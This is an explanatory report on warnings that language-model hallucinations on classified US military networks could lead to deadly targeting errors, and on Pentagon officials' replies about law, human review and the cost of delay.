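# Warnings that AI hallucinations on classified military networks could be deadly, and the Pentagon's answers

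## What was reported in February 2026

In late 2025, the United States Department of Defense began offering commercial artificial intelligence to its whole workforce. During 2026 it extended the effort to classified networks, the closed government networks that hold secret information. The products are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which is called hallucination. AI researchers have warned that hallucinations could kill people if they occur on a classified network, where officers may plan missions and choose targets. Pentagon officials say they should be free to use commercial models for anything American law allows.

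Both positions appeared in a Reuters story published on 11 February 2026. David Jeans and Deepa Seetharaman wrote that the Pentagon was pressing the leading AI companies to offer their tools on classified networks without many of the restrictions placed on other customers. The story is short and has only a few lines on errors, so their exact wording matters.

### The Reuters story

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told technology executives at a White House event on Tuesday, 10 February, that the military aimed to have AI models on both its unclassified and classified networks. Reuters attributed this account to two people familiar with the matter. An official who asked for anonymity told Reuters that the Pentagon was "moving to deploy frontier AI capabilities across all classification levels". "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most advanced current models.

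Reuters could not determine how or when the Pentagon planned to put chatbots on classified networks. This is a large gap because the danger of an error depends on the task. The same chatbot might summarize meeting minutes or sort reports about a possible target, and Reuters did not specify which kind of work the Pentagon had in mind.

Jeans and Seetharaman wrote that military officials hope to use AI to pull information together and help shape decisions, but that the tools can make mistakes and even invent information that sounds plausible at first. They gave the warning in one sentence: "Such mistakes in classified settings could have deadly consequences, AI researchers say." They named no researcher, cited no study, described no case and did not estimate how likely deaths were. Several researchers have argued the point at length elsewhere, under their own names.

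Reuters wrote of mistakes and did not use the word "hallucination". The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, added the word when it retold the story, saying that hallucinations could have deadly consequences in military settings. This narrows the warning, because a language model can make a dangerous mistake without stating anything false. For example, if a summary of twelve reports leaves out the one that mentions a school, every sentence in the summary may still be true. Hallucination is one of several kinds of error, though it is the most distinctive and the hardest to spot by reading alone.

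Reuters covered the Pentagon's side about as briefly. It reported that AI companies try to limit the harm their products do by building safeguards into the models and asking customers to follow certain guidelines. A company's rules for how customers may use its models are called its usage policy. Pentagon officials "have bristled at such restrictions", Reuters reported, and argue that they should be able to deploy commercial tools as long as they comply with American law.

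The reply in the February story answers the companies but hardly answers the researchers, because it concerns whether a use is lawful and does not address accuracy. An officer can ask a model a lawful question for a lawful purpose and still receive a false answer. Officials have since given fuller reasons for their confidence.

The companies' restrictions do not do much to prevent hallucinations either. Anthropic had told military officials that it did not want its technology used to target weapons autonomously or to conduct surveillance inside the United States. These conditions do not make a model more truthful. The main link between the restrictions and the warnings about hallucinations is that a usage policy can keep a model out of certain jobs, including some in which a false answer might kill people.

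### What a hallucination is

A language model is an AI system that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it repeatedly until it becomes good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and writes documents. It generates its reply to a user's request piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it.

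Likely continuations are often true, particularly when the model was trained on many correct accounts of the subject or the user has supplied the relevant documents. When the model has few or none of the relevant facts, it still produces a likely sentence, with the grammar, tone and detail of a true one. Readers can't tell from the sentence's form whether it is true, and no step in the process checks it against the facts unless somebody builds a separate one.

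Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a model twenty reports on a missile site and asks for a one-paragraph summary. Most of the paragraph is correct, but one sentence reads, "The building north of the site has stood empty since January." None of the reports mentions who uses that building. The sentence is specific, written in the expected style, and surrounded by accurate ones. A planner who relies on it will conclude that a strike on the site puts nobody next door at risk. To find the error, the analyst has to go back to the reports, which the analyst had hoped to avoid.

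### Administrative work and classified work

Most of the AI tools that companies had built for the US military by February 2026 ran only on unclassified networks, which the military typically uses for administration. The main example is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for offering commercial models to its staff. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, the platform opened in December 2025 and operates at Impact Level 5. The Pentagon's Impact Levels grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for "controlled unclassified information", unclassified material that the government still protects.

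*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives a fair idea of how people at the Pentagon use AI, and puts the number of users at 1.5 million by June. A hallucination in a report to Congress is serious because it may mislead legislators or embarrass the department. But many people handle such a report, and somebody can correct it the following week.

Classified work begins at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data. Accounts of level 7 differ. Martin (2026) wrote in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that both levels stop at "secret". Two specialist outlets place level 7 higher. DefenseScoop extends it to top secret information, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Their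 account is more credible, and it means the Pentagon's plans include systems at the highest level of classification.

Reuters gave mission planning and weapons targeting as examples of what happens on these networks. In such work, a language model is usually part of a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. The model does not fire weapons itself, so its errors cause harm only when someone believes them and acts on them. That person often acts quickly and relies on material that few others have clearance to see, and a mistaken strike cannot be undone.

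Still, a network's classification reflects how secret its information is, not how dangerous the work is. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center, welcomed the spread of AI to classified systems largely because of the paperwork. She told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon is "a world of paper", and that much of its work consists of printing briefing papers, filling in rigid forms and formatting talking points. The phrase "classified settings" in the researchers' warning is therefore a rough stand-in for tasks in which an error can kill, since it also covers a good deal of office work.

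### Which models reached classified networks, and when

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Of the four, only Anthropic had its models, known as Claude, in classified work at that stage, through a partnership with the data company Palantir. The government still had to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

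The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was deep inside the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that US forces use to combine intelligence and manage targets. Its source was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He said that Maven gives troops a single picture of intelligence from many sensors. He also mentioned an image, circulated after US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, that showed Claude running alongside Maven during the operation. If he is right, the researchers' warning already applied to a system in use when Reuters published it, and the Pentagon's new plan was to add more models and loosen the conditions.

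In the week of the Reuters story, OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil and to drop many of its usual restrictions there, though some remained. Google and xAI had already struck similar deals. OpenAI said its agreement covered only unclassified use and that any other use would need a new or modified agreement.

The further agreement came a little over two weeks later. On 27 February, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, President Donald Trump directed government agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months for a handover to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks.

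That deal appears to have been reached on 27 February, though many accounts give the 28th. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is dated the 28th but places the agreement "yesterday", and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) appeared at 3:12 a.m. Universal Time on the 28th, when it was still the evening of the 27th in Washington. OpenAI's models would be available for "all lawful purposes", but would run only in the cloud and with the company's own safeguards in place. On reliability, the contract repeats a Pentagon directive that requires testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. It is not clear that this requirement covers a chatbot that summarizes reports for an analyst.

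The military did not start using a model as soon as it signed a contract for it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that US forces were using Anthropic's tools in operations in Iran in mid-March. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing them.

The largest group of agreements came on 1 May. The Pentagon's morning announcement named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Michael's office added Oracle a few hours later, according to an update to Breaking Defense's story. Some reports therefore count eight companies, while others, including Deutsche Welle's, count seven. The correct count is eight. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's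 name for the Defense Department), lists them all.

Michael described the eight companies as a mix of firms with proprietary models, suppliers of open-source models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The list includes Grok under SpaceX, which now includes Grok's maker, xAI, according to the July letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 and "lawful operational use". The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling details, and DefenseScoop could not establish which companies were already authorized to operate on the classified networks.

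A deal can take a long time to produce a working product even where the stakes are lower. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only on 31 August, more than six months after the February agreement. Tucker (2026) attributed the delay to months of security testing in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Grok arrived the same day, and both joined Gemini, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

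On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. The Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", he said, and the rest would follow by the end of the month. That would be nearly five weeks after Hegseth's six-month deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports him saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. Neither user preference nor speed shows how often each model is wrong.

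On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon therefore still had its legal ground for it when Michael's deadline arrived five days later.

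## Why researchers say model errors could kill

Several specialists have argued publicly that model errors could kill, although nothing published shows that they were the unnamed researchers in the Reuters story.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, has made the fullest case that model errors could kill. She was a safety engineer on nuclear and aviation systems before joining OpenAI, where she worked on its first safety frameworks, according to Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, directs the robotics and automation center at George Mason University. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, she called for a ban in weapon systems on generative AI, which produces text, images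 or sound and is best known in the form of language models.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose roughly 3,000 members study how people work with machines, asked Congress in March 2026 to restrict AI in defense. Even Anthropic, which was selling its models to the Pentagon, said they were not reliable enough for weapons that operate without a person.

### The argument

"AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions," Khlaaf said in a comment reproduced in AI Now Institute's *The Destruction in Gaza*. In a written statement published in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026), she called hallucination an inherent property of language models.

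Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is permanent, but Cummings's argument does not depend on that. She objects that nobody can predict when a hallucination will occur. If engineers knew that a self-driving car tended to see phantom objects in tunnels because of shadows, she writes, they could make the headlights brighter there. Nobody has comparable knowledge of where language models fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a CBS interview replayed in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that the industry has not solved.

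The errors also look like correct answers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, warned that such falsehoods can be hard to detect in a fast, high-pressure military setting, and that models summarizing surveillance data can add details that aren't in the data. A reviewer therefore can't save time by checking only the passages that look doubtful.

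War makes this worse because it keeps producing situations unlike those in the training data. A model's past performance is a poor guide to how it will do on unfamiliar material, and in war some of that material comes from an enemy trying to deceive. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) go further in *Mind the Gap*, writing that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That is too strong for current models, which handle many problems that do not appear in their training.

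Cummings gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq put up an English-language sign identifying a plant as a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant, saying that the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. People still argue over whether it made milk or weapons. Officers had to weigh what the plant had made in the past, whether Iraq could have converted it, and how likely the sign was to be a trick. A model asked to summarize the evidence could easily have turned that uncertainty into a confident finding.

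Much of Cummings's evidence that models reason badly comes from tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In one test, GPT-4 produced a successful plan without help in about 12 percent of attempts. Current models plan far better, so this part of her paper is out of date. Better reasoning would not solve the milk factory problem, however, because it cannot supply facts that nobody has.

When a model's answer is wrong, it is hard to find out why. A large model computes each word from billions of numerical settings, and engineers cannot simply read the reason for a sentence off them. If they ask the model for its reasons, it generates more text, which may also be wrong. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that after a bad strike, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model had faulty data, followed its instructions or hallucinated. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles include traceability.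 Heather Roff, their main author, told WBUR that this meant being able to work out where the errors are.

Sometimes the military cannot establish whether AI played a part in a strike. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, worked with The Independent to examine a US strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024. A military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. In an interview for Amanpour and Company's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf said that recording each AI recommendation would be a trivial engineering task. She is probably right, and such records would help establish when AI was used, though they would not explain why a model produced a particular output.

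Finally, targeting leaves operators little time to check a system's output. Khlaaf said in the same interview that they typically have a few seconds to decide whether to act on it. She also cited a military goal of selecting a thousand targets an hour with Maven, and a claim that 20 people using it could replace 2,000. At that pace, 20 people dividing the targets evenly would have 72 seconds for each, though this calculation combines two separate figures and doesn't describe an actual operation.

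The pressure can also grow as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks a force has worked through its target list and begins demanding new targets. Analysts have probably had less time to study these and may not find a mistake until after the strike. Critics raised the same worry about speed at a hearing in Washington in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

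The argument depends on a plausible error reaching a hurried person who has no other source for the facts. Someone with time can check a doubtful memo, and a unit will soon stop using a system with obvious faults. This shows how errors could cause deaths, but not how often they would. Khlaaf often puts the accuracy of these systems at around 50 percent, but some of the figures she relies on describe older image-recognition software and cannot be applied to current language models.

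### How a false sentence could reach a strike

Suppose a model writes that the building beside the missile site "has stood empty since January" when it is full of families. The path from that error to a strike is hypothetical, but each step resembles work that militaries already do or that companies offer to do for them.

The risk starts when the analyst asks about civilians near the site, because the twenty reports do not say who uses the building. Instructing the model to use only the reports, and to write "not stated" where they lack the answer, makes an invented answer less likely, but the model may not follow the instruction every time.

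The model then writes its summary, with the false sentence in the middle. The error is easiest to catch at this point, because the analyst still has the twenty reports and can look for the passage behind each statement. This check takes time, even with software that speeds it up by linking every sentence to its source, so that a sentence with no link, or with a link to an irrelevant passage, stands out.

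Next, somebody turns the summary into a formatted report. The form has a box for nearby buildings, and the entry now reads "Adjacent structure: unoccupied." It is shorter and looks more official than the original sentence, and the reader can no longer tell that a model wrote it. Software may also do this step. Khlaaf and colleagues noted that the defense contractor Primer Technologies had advertised a platform that would generate targeting reports automatically from publicly available information. If a later report repeats the entry, a reader may mistake the two reports for independent sources that agree. A form that required the original report's number and the date somebody observed the building would stop the error, because nobody could supply either.

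A planner now proposes the site for attack, a step called target nomination, and estimates how many civilians a strike would endanger. Because the building is supposedly empty, the estimate is lower, and the planner may also choose a different bomb or hour for the attack. Language models have already come close to this step. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran.

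Fresh observation could stop the error here. In *What is the kill chain*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes an attack as a sequence from finding a target to assessing the result. One early stage is to fix the target's exact position and confirm its status. A drone that watched the area for a day would probably record people going in and out of the building, but a planner who believes the building is empty has little reason to request one.

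The nomination then goes to an officer. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes an officer who reviews the recommendations and either authorizes a strike or forwards the package for further approval. That officer could ask who saw that the building was empty, and when, and hold the strike until someone answered, but the entry looks like every other entry on the form.

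By this point several people have handled the sentence, and how much protection they give depends on whether they checked it separately. If four reviewers would each miss one false sentence in ten, and all four check the evidence independently, one false sentence in 10,000 gets past them. If only the first reviewer checks and the others trust that check, one in ten gets through.

Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic conversations. By her account, a model confused "payment" with "payload", which led to people being added to a target list before someone caught the mistake. The episode gives some support to both sides, since the error reached the list but human checking then worked. It also shows that an error can enter during translation, before anything is summarized. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*,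 from the British defense think tank RUSI, mentions intercepted communications in several languages as material that such software might sift and combine.

An omission, such as the missing report about a school, would be harder to stop than an invention because the links would all work. Only someone who reads the original reports or looks at the place again would notice it.

### When the person approving defers to the machine

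On that path the model only supports a person's decision, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. In her statement to Hendrix and colleagues, Khlaaf called the distinction "superficial" in practice because the person in the loop is likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Khlaaf's claim depends on how many of a model's wrong targets the human reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves all of them, the mistaken strikes are the same as those of a fully autonomous weapon that acts on every proposal. A reviewer who rejected nine in ten would prevent 90 percent of those strikes. Khlaaf is in effect saying that under the time pressure of war, reviewers approve nearly all of the wrong targets.

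The number of mistaken strikes also depends on the number of proposals. If 5 percent of proposals are wrong and reviewers approve a fifth of the wrong ones, 100 proposals lead to one mistaken strike on average, and 1,000 lead to ten. A military that uses AI to find targets faster can therefore make more fatal mistakes even if its reviewers are as careful as before.

Khlaaf argues that if Anthropic's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support. This follows only if the people reviewing the models' output almost always defer to it. A hospital can sensibly let a student draft prescriptions that a doctor must sign, even though it would never let the student prescribe alone. But this fails if the doctor signs without reading, and Khlaaf thinks military reviewers are often in that position.

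Others put more weight on whether people or AI hold the authority. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. In *AI on the battlefield*, Desmarais reports that Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations said Claude did "more mundane tasks" for the US military in Venezuela and Iran, such as collecting or analyzing satellite images, and that people interpreted the results before acting.

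Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, said in Scientific American that people who approve a list of targets supervise the process but still come to rely on AI to choose the targets. How thoroughly they vet its choices, he said, is a separate question. An officer can therefore make the decision, as Deptula says, and still add nothing to it, as Khlaaf says.

### What each of them would forbid

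The specialists who warn about unreliable models want different things. Khlaaf told Amanpour and Company that the models should be kept away from any targeting. She has no such objection to using them for emails, where a mistake would not kill anyone, though she told Desmarais that she questions whether they can succeed in any military setting.

Cummings would bar generative AI from weapon systems, "even as an assistive tool", until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have realistic places to test. She takes seriously the objection that such systems cannot mature without real-world exposure, and proposes a national research program and physical test ranges in response. She points out that military drones had 30 years of development before their first deployment, while generative AI had no military development. She is hardly hostile to defense technology, as the Office of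 Naval Research partly funded the paper and she was advising Palantir's privacy and civil liberties committee when the conference accepted it.

She lists translation among the harmless uses. The mistranslated intercept suggests that it isn't always harmless, because translation becomes part of targeting once somebody uses the result to choose a target.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further than either of them. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system, generative or not, as the basis for targeting decisions until governments agree on rules. That would also cover the older image-recognition programs.

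In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society asks Congress to prohibit AI in defense and other critical work unless the system has proper safeguards and has passed careful tests in the setting where people will use it. The tests would have to show that users can detect and respond to the AI's errors. A targeting assistant that met these conditions could go into service, which neither Khlaaf nor Human Rights Watch would accept today.

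Anthropic objects only to full autonomy in weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as those that select and engage targets with no human involvement. He supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defense. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. In a later statement, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines* (2026), he said that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians.

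Anthropic deserves some belief when it calls its own product unreliable, particularly since it lost government contracts over the matter. But it also gained from its stance, with TechCentral.ie reporting a sharp rise in downloads of Claude. Cummings gives Amodei little credit. "He caused this mess," she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported that some experts were frustrated that years of AI marketing had persuaded the government to use the technology for high-stakes tasks.

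*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of the two rival companies have backed the same limit. They signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse government requests to use AI for autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. Signing the letter does not show that they would accept AI advice on targets when a person approves the strike.

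Anthropic does accept it, at least in part. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the jobs Claude was already doing for the military, and he did not object to them. The false sentence about the empty building would arise in that kind of work. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not prevent the strike, because an officer approves it.

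## How Pentagon officials answer the warning

Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's AI work, accepts that AI makes mistakes. He and other officials argue that existing law and military rules already govern how troops use it, that people make the decisions, that delay also causes deaths, and that the military can give AI more freedom where an error would do little harm. The policy they are defending dates from a month before the Reuters story.

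### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out that policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 9 January. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven projects to lead this change. He wanted one of them, GenAI.mil, to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". Hegseth had already given this order when the official used almost the same words to Reuters in February.

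Agent Network, another of the seven projects, gives some indication of what the models would do, which Reuters left unclear. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Hegseth wanted agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the plan included work in which a false statement by a model could get people killed.

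Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the AI industry's word for getting a system to do what people intend. Hegseth did not define the term, and engineers more often treat hallucination as a reliability problem, so it is unclear whether he had false answers in mind. He did not estimate either risk.

Hegseth also told the department to get the latest models to its forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He called for an end to "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The wording could mean that testing slows AI down or that something else slows testing down. The first reading is more likely because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

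The memorandum addresses truthfulness only in relation to ideology. Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. He did not mention hallucination. The progress measures he ordered cover speed of deployment, how much staff use the systems, and effect on the mission. Mission effect could include accuracy if someone chose to measure it.

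### Existing law and military rules

Michael told reporters in February, "We want guardrails," but he wanted them "tuned for military applications", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* (2026). He argued that Congress writes the laws, agencies write regulations under them, and the military complies. In his view, a company that adds its own policies on top takes a decision away from elected officials, which is "not democratic". He said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that people have to trust the military "to do the right thing".

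Michael also had a practical objection to Anthropic's terms. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025, he found 25 pages of them, including a ban on using the company's models to plan strikes. Anthropic offered exceptions for particular situations, but he said he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need. By his account, Anthropic suggested that he call whenever he needed another. Anthropic has called that account "patently false". Whoever is right, Michael has a point that commanders can't negotiate with a supplier during a missile attack.

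This is a good reply to Anthropic, but most of the critics are not asking for companies to run the military. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society took its request to Congress, and Human Rights Watch addressed governments. Michael accepts that Congress could set new limits. In All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), a podcast interview from 6 March, he said, "If Congress wants to act, great." Anthropic itself acknowledged that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", in a statement that it repeated after the podcast, reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

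Law could still help with hallucinations if it required people to check AI output. The law of war partly does this by requiring attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. An officer who ordered a strike based on one unchecked summary might well break it. Michael also pointed to the Pentagon's internal policies and safety tests, so his answer addresses part of the researchers' point, provided that the rules stay in force and people follow them.

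Both are open to doubt. Hegseth's memorandum told Michael's own office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Much of the Pentagon's guidance on AI, including its directive on autonomous weapons, is internal policy, so the board could waive it. This power does not show that the board has waived a safety test, but it weakens Michael's assurance that existing rules will hold.

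Staff do not always follow the guidance either. In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons that recognize targets, which are not chatbots, so the finding bears more on the Pentagon's discipline with AI in general than on hallucinations.

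Safety standards also seem to vary from office to office. After a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led to an armed boarding, officials told CNN that different parts of the government used different tools and followed different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

### People make the decisions

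Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, gave the clearest version of this answer during the first week of the war with Iran. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that the AI tools do not replace military leaders "or make targeting decisions" (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). He said that choosing a target involves a rigorous legal process that includes commanders.

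Senior figures have repeated the assurance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" in a video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). At a Pentagon briefing in April, he said humans are "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Good Morning America (2026) reported that President Trump told Time magazine that month that a human would always make lethal decisions.

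If these statements are accurate, no chatbot is choosing whom to kill by itself. Khlaaf's objection still applies, because the officer who makes the final decision may defer to a false claim from a chatbot.

Hawkins had a better argument, which has received less attention. He said that AI does the initial screening of incoming data, leaving human analysts free for higher-level analysis and "verification".

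That could work. An analyst with 1,000 reports to read in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. If a model picks out the 100 that matter, the analyst has nearly five minutes for each, enough to compare a claim with its source and notice that something is missing. A reviewer with that much time is far more likely to catch an invented detail than the hurried operator in Khlaaf's account.

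The benefit disappears if commanders use the saved time to demand more output, as Michael's own example suggests they might. He told an audience in February that an analyst who can review 1,000 satellite images could review a million with AI. Cooper also praised AI for reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. Cutting the time spent searching files may do no harm, but cutting the time spent checking that sharply would remove the protection that Hawkins described. Neither Michael nor Cooper said how much time analysts now spend on checking.

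US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds, but that pace is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each target. Michael told the All-In hosts that the military prepares its plans long in advance and keeps updating them, so planners may have spent years on some of the targets. The more worrying period would come later, when the prepared list ran out.

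Screening also carries a risk that later checking cannremove, because analysts verify only what the model passes on to them. How much this matters depends on what people would have done without the software. Nobody was going to look at a million satellite images by hand, so a program that finds even some of the important ones is a gain. But an analyst with only twenty reports could have read them all, so screening may miss something the analyst would have found.

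Asked in February about GenAI.mil, where staff use chatbots for ordinary work, Michael said that the department always encourages people to check the facts in what AI has written, "just as you do in your consumer life". This is sensible advice for a task like writing a job description, but it is only encouragement, with no check that staff have followed it. He was also talking about an unclassified network.

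Craig Martell was less relaxed when he was the Pentagon's head of AI. He told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the danger of generative AI was that "it takes a very high cognitive load to validate the output", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024). The researchers now make a similar point. Models have improved greatly since he testified, but comparing a fluent paragraph with its sources is no less tiring, and better models may even make people less inclined to try.

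This answer addresses part of the researchers' point. Officials are right that human review sometimes stops false statements. Experiments on reviewers could show whether it does so often enough, but officials have offered assurances instead.

### The cost of delay

Michael argues that critics tend to count the people a faulty model might kill but not those who might die because the military had no model. His favorite example is a night attack on a base by hundreds of drones, too many and too fast for people to shoot down. A laser controlled by AI could destroy them, and he says the troops sleeping there would die if the Pentagon waited for perfect software.

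Michael fears losing a tool as well as waiting for one. After the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir how the military had used Claude. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software or add a restriction that blocked an operation, "putting real lives at risk". Anthropic has called this account false and says it raised only routine technical matters. Michael's general concern is still reasonable, because a unit that has reorganized its work around a model is in trouble if the model stops working during a mission.

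Officials also cite competition with China. In his memorandum, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told senators on 30 April, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting as one of the uses. Michael told the All-In hosts that China was stealing American models and would use them without safeguards. He saw no sense in American forces fighting with a more restricted version of their own country's technology.

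Being first helps only if the tool's output is reliable enough to act on. A force that receives wrong information sooner gains nothing and may bomb the wrong building while the right target gets away. The race is therefore a reason to want models that are both fast and accurate. It supports accepting more errors in some jobs, but only those where the advantage from speed outweighs the harm from the errors.

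People make fatal mistakes too. Michael mentioned a Kuwaiti aircraft that hit an American one because its crew could not identify the other plane. He also compared military AI with self-driving cars, which look alarming but may crash less often than human drivers. This argument is the hardest part of the Pentagon's case for a researcher to dismiss. If analysts working alone wrongly identify two targets in every hundred, and analysts with a model wrongly identify one, then keeping the model off the network would lead to more deaths.

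But Michael gave neither of the numbers the comparison needs. His examples also come from air defense, where the system mostly has to recognize an object and react in time. A language model that summarizes intelligence does a different job and fails in a different way, so evidence that a computer can tell a drone from a passenger jet would not show that the model can tell whether a building is occupied.

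Hegseth also argues for moving quickly because the military will learn by using the systems. He wanted operators to try AI in the field and report back within days, and wrote of "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning". This approach has worked well for software companies because a failed update annoys customers, who quickly complain. A hallucination in a target file may never be noticed, or may be noticed only after it has led to the destruction of a house.

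The 30-day target makes such learning harder because a unit that has spent months finding out where one model goes wrong would have to start again, at least in part, with the next. Actual deliveries have been much slower, as ChatGPT's long wait to join GenAI.mil shows. The delay frustrates officials but gives testers time to work. Some officers share the researchers' unease, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

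The argument that delay is riskier than error partly answers the researchers, and some of them should take it more seriously. Khlaaf would keep the models out of all targeting, which would lead to more mistakes if the models would have prevented more than they caused. But Hegseth applied the argument to every use at once. Moving slowly may well be riskier than error when a clerk formats a memo, but he gave no reason to think the same is true when a planner nominates a target.

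### More autonomy where mistakes do less harm

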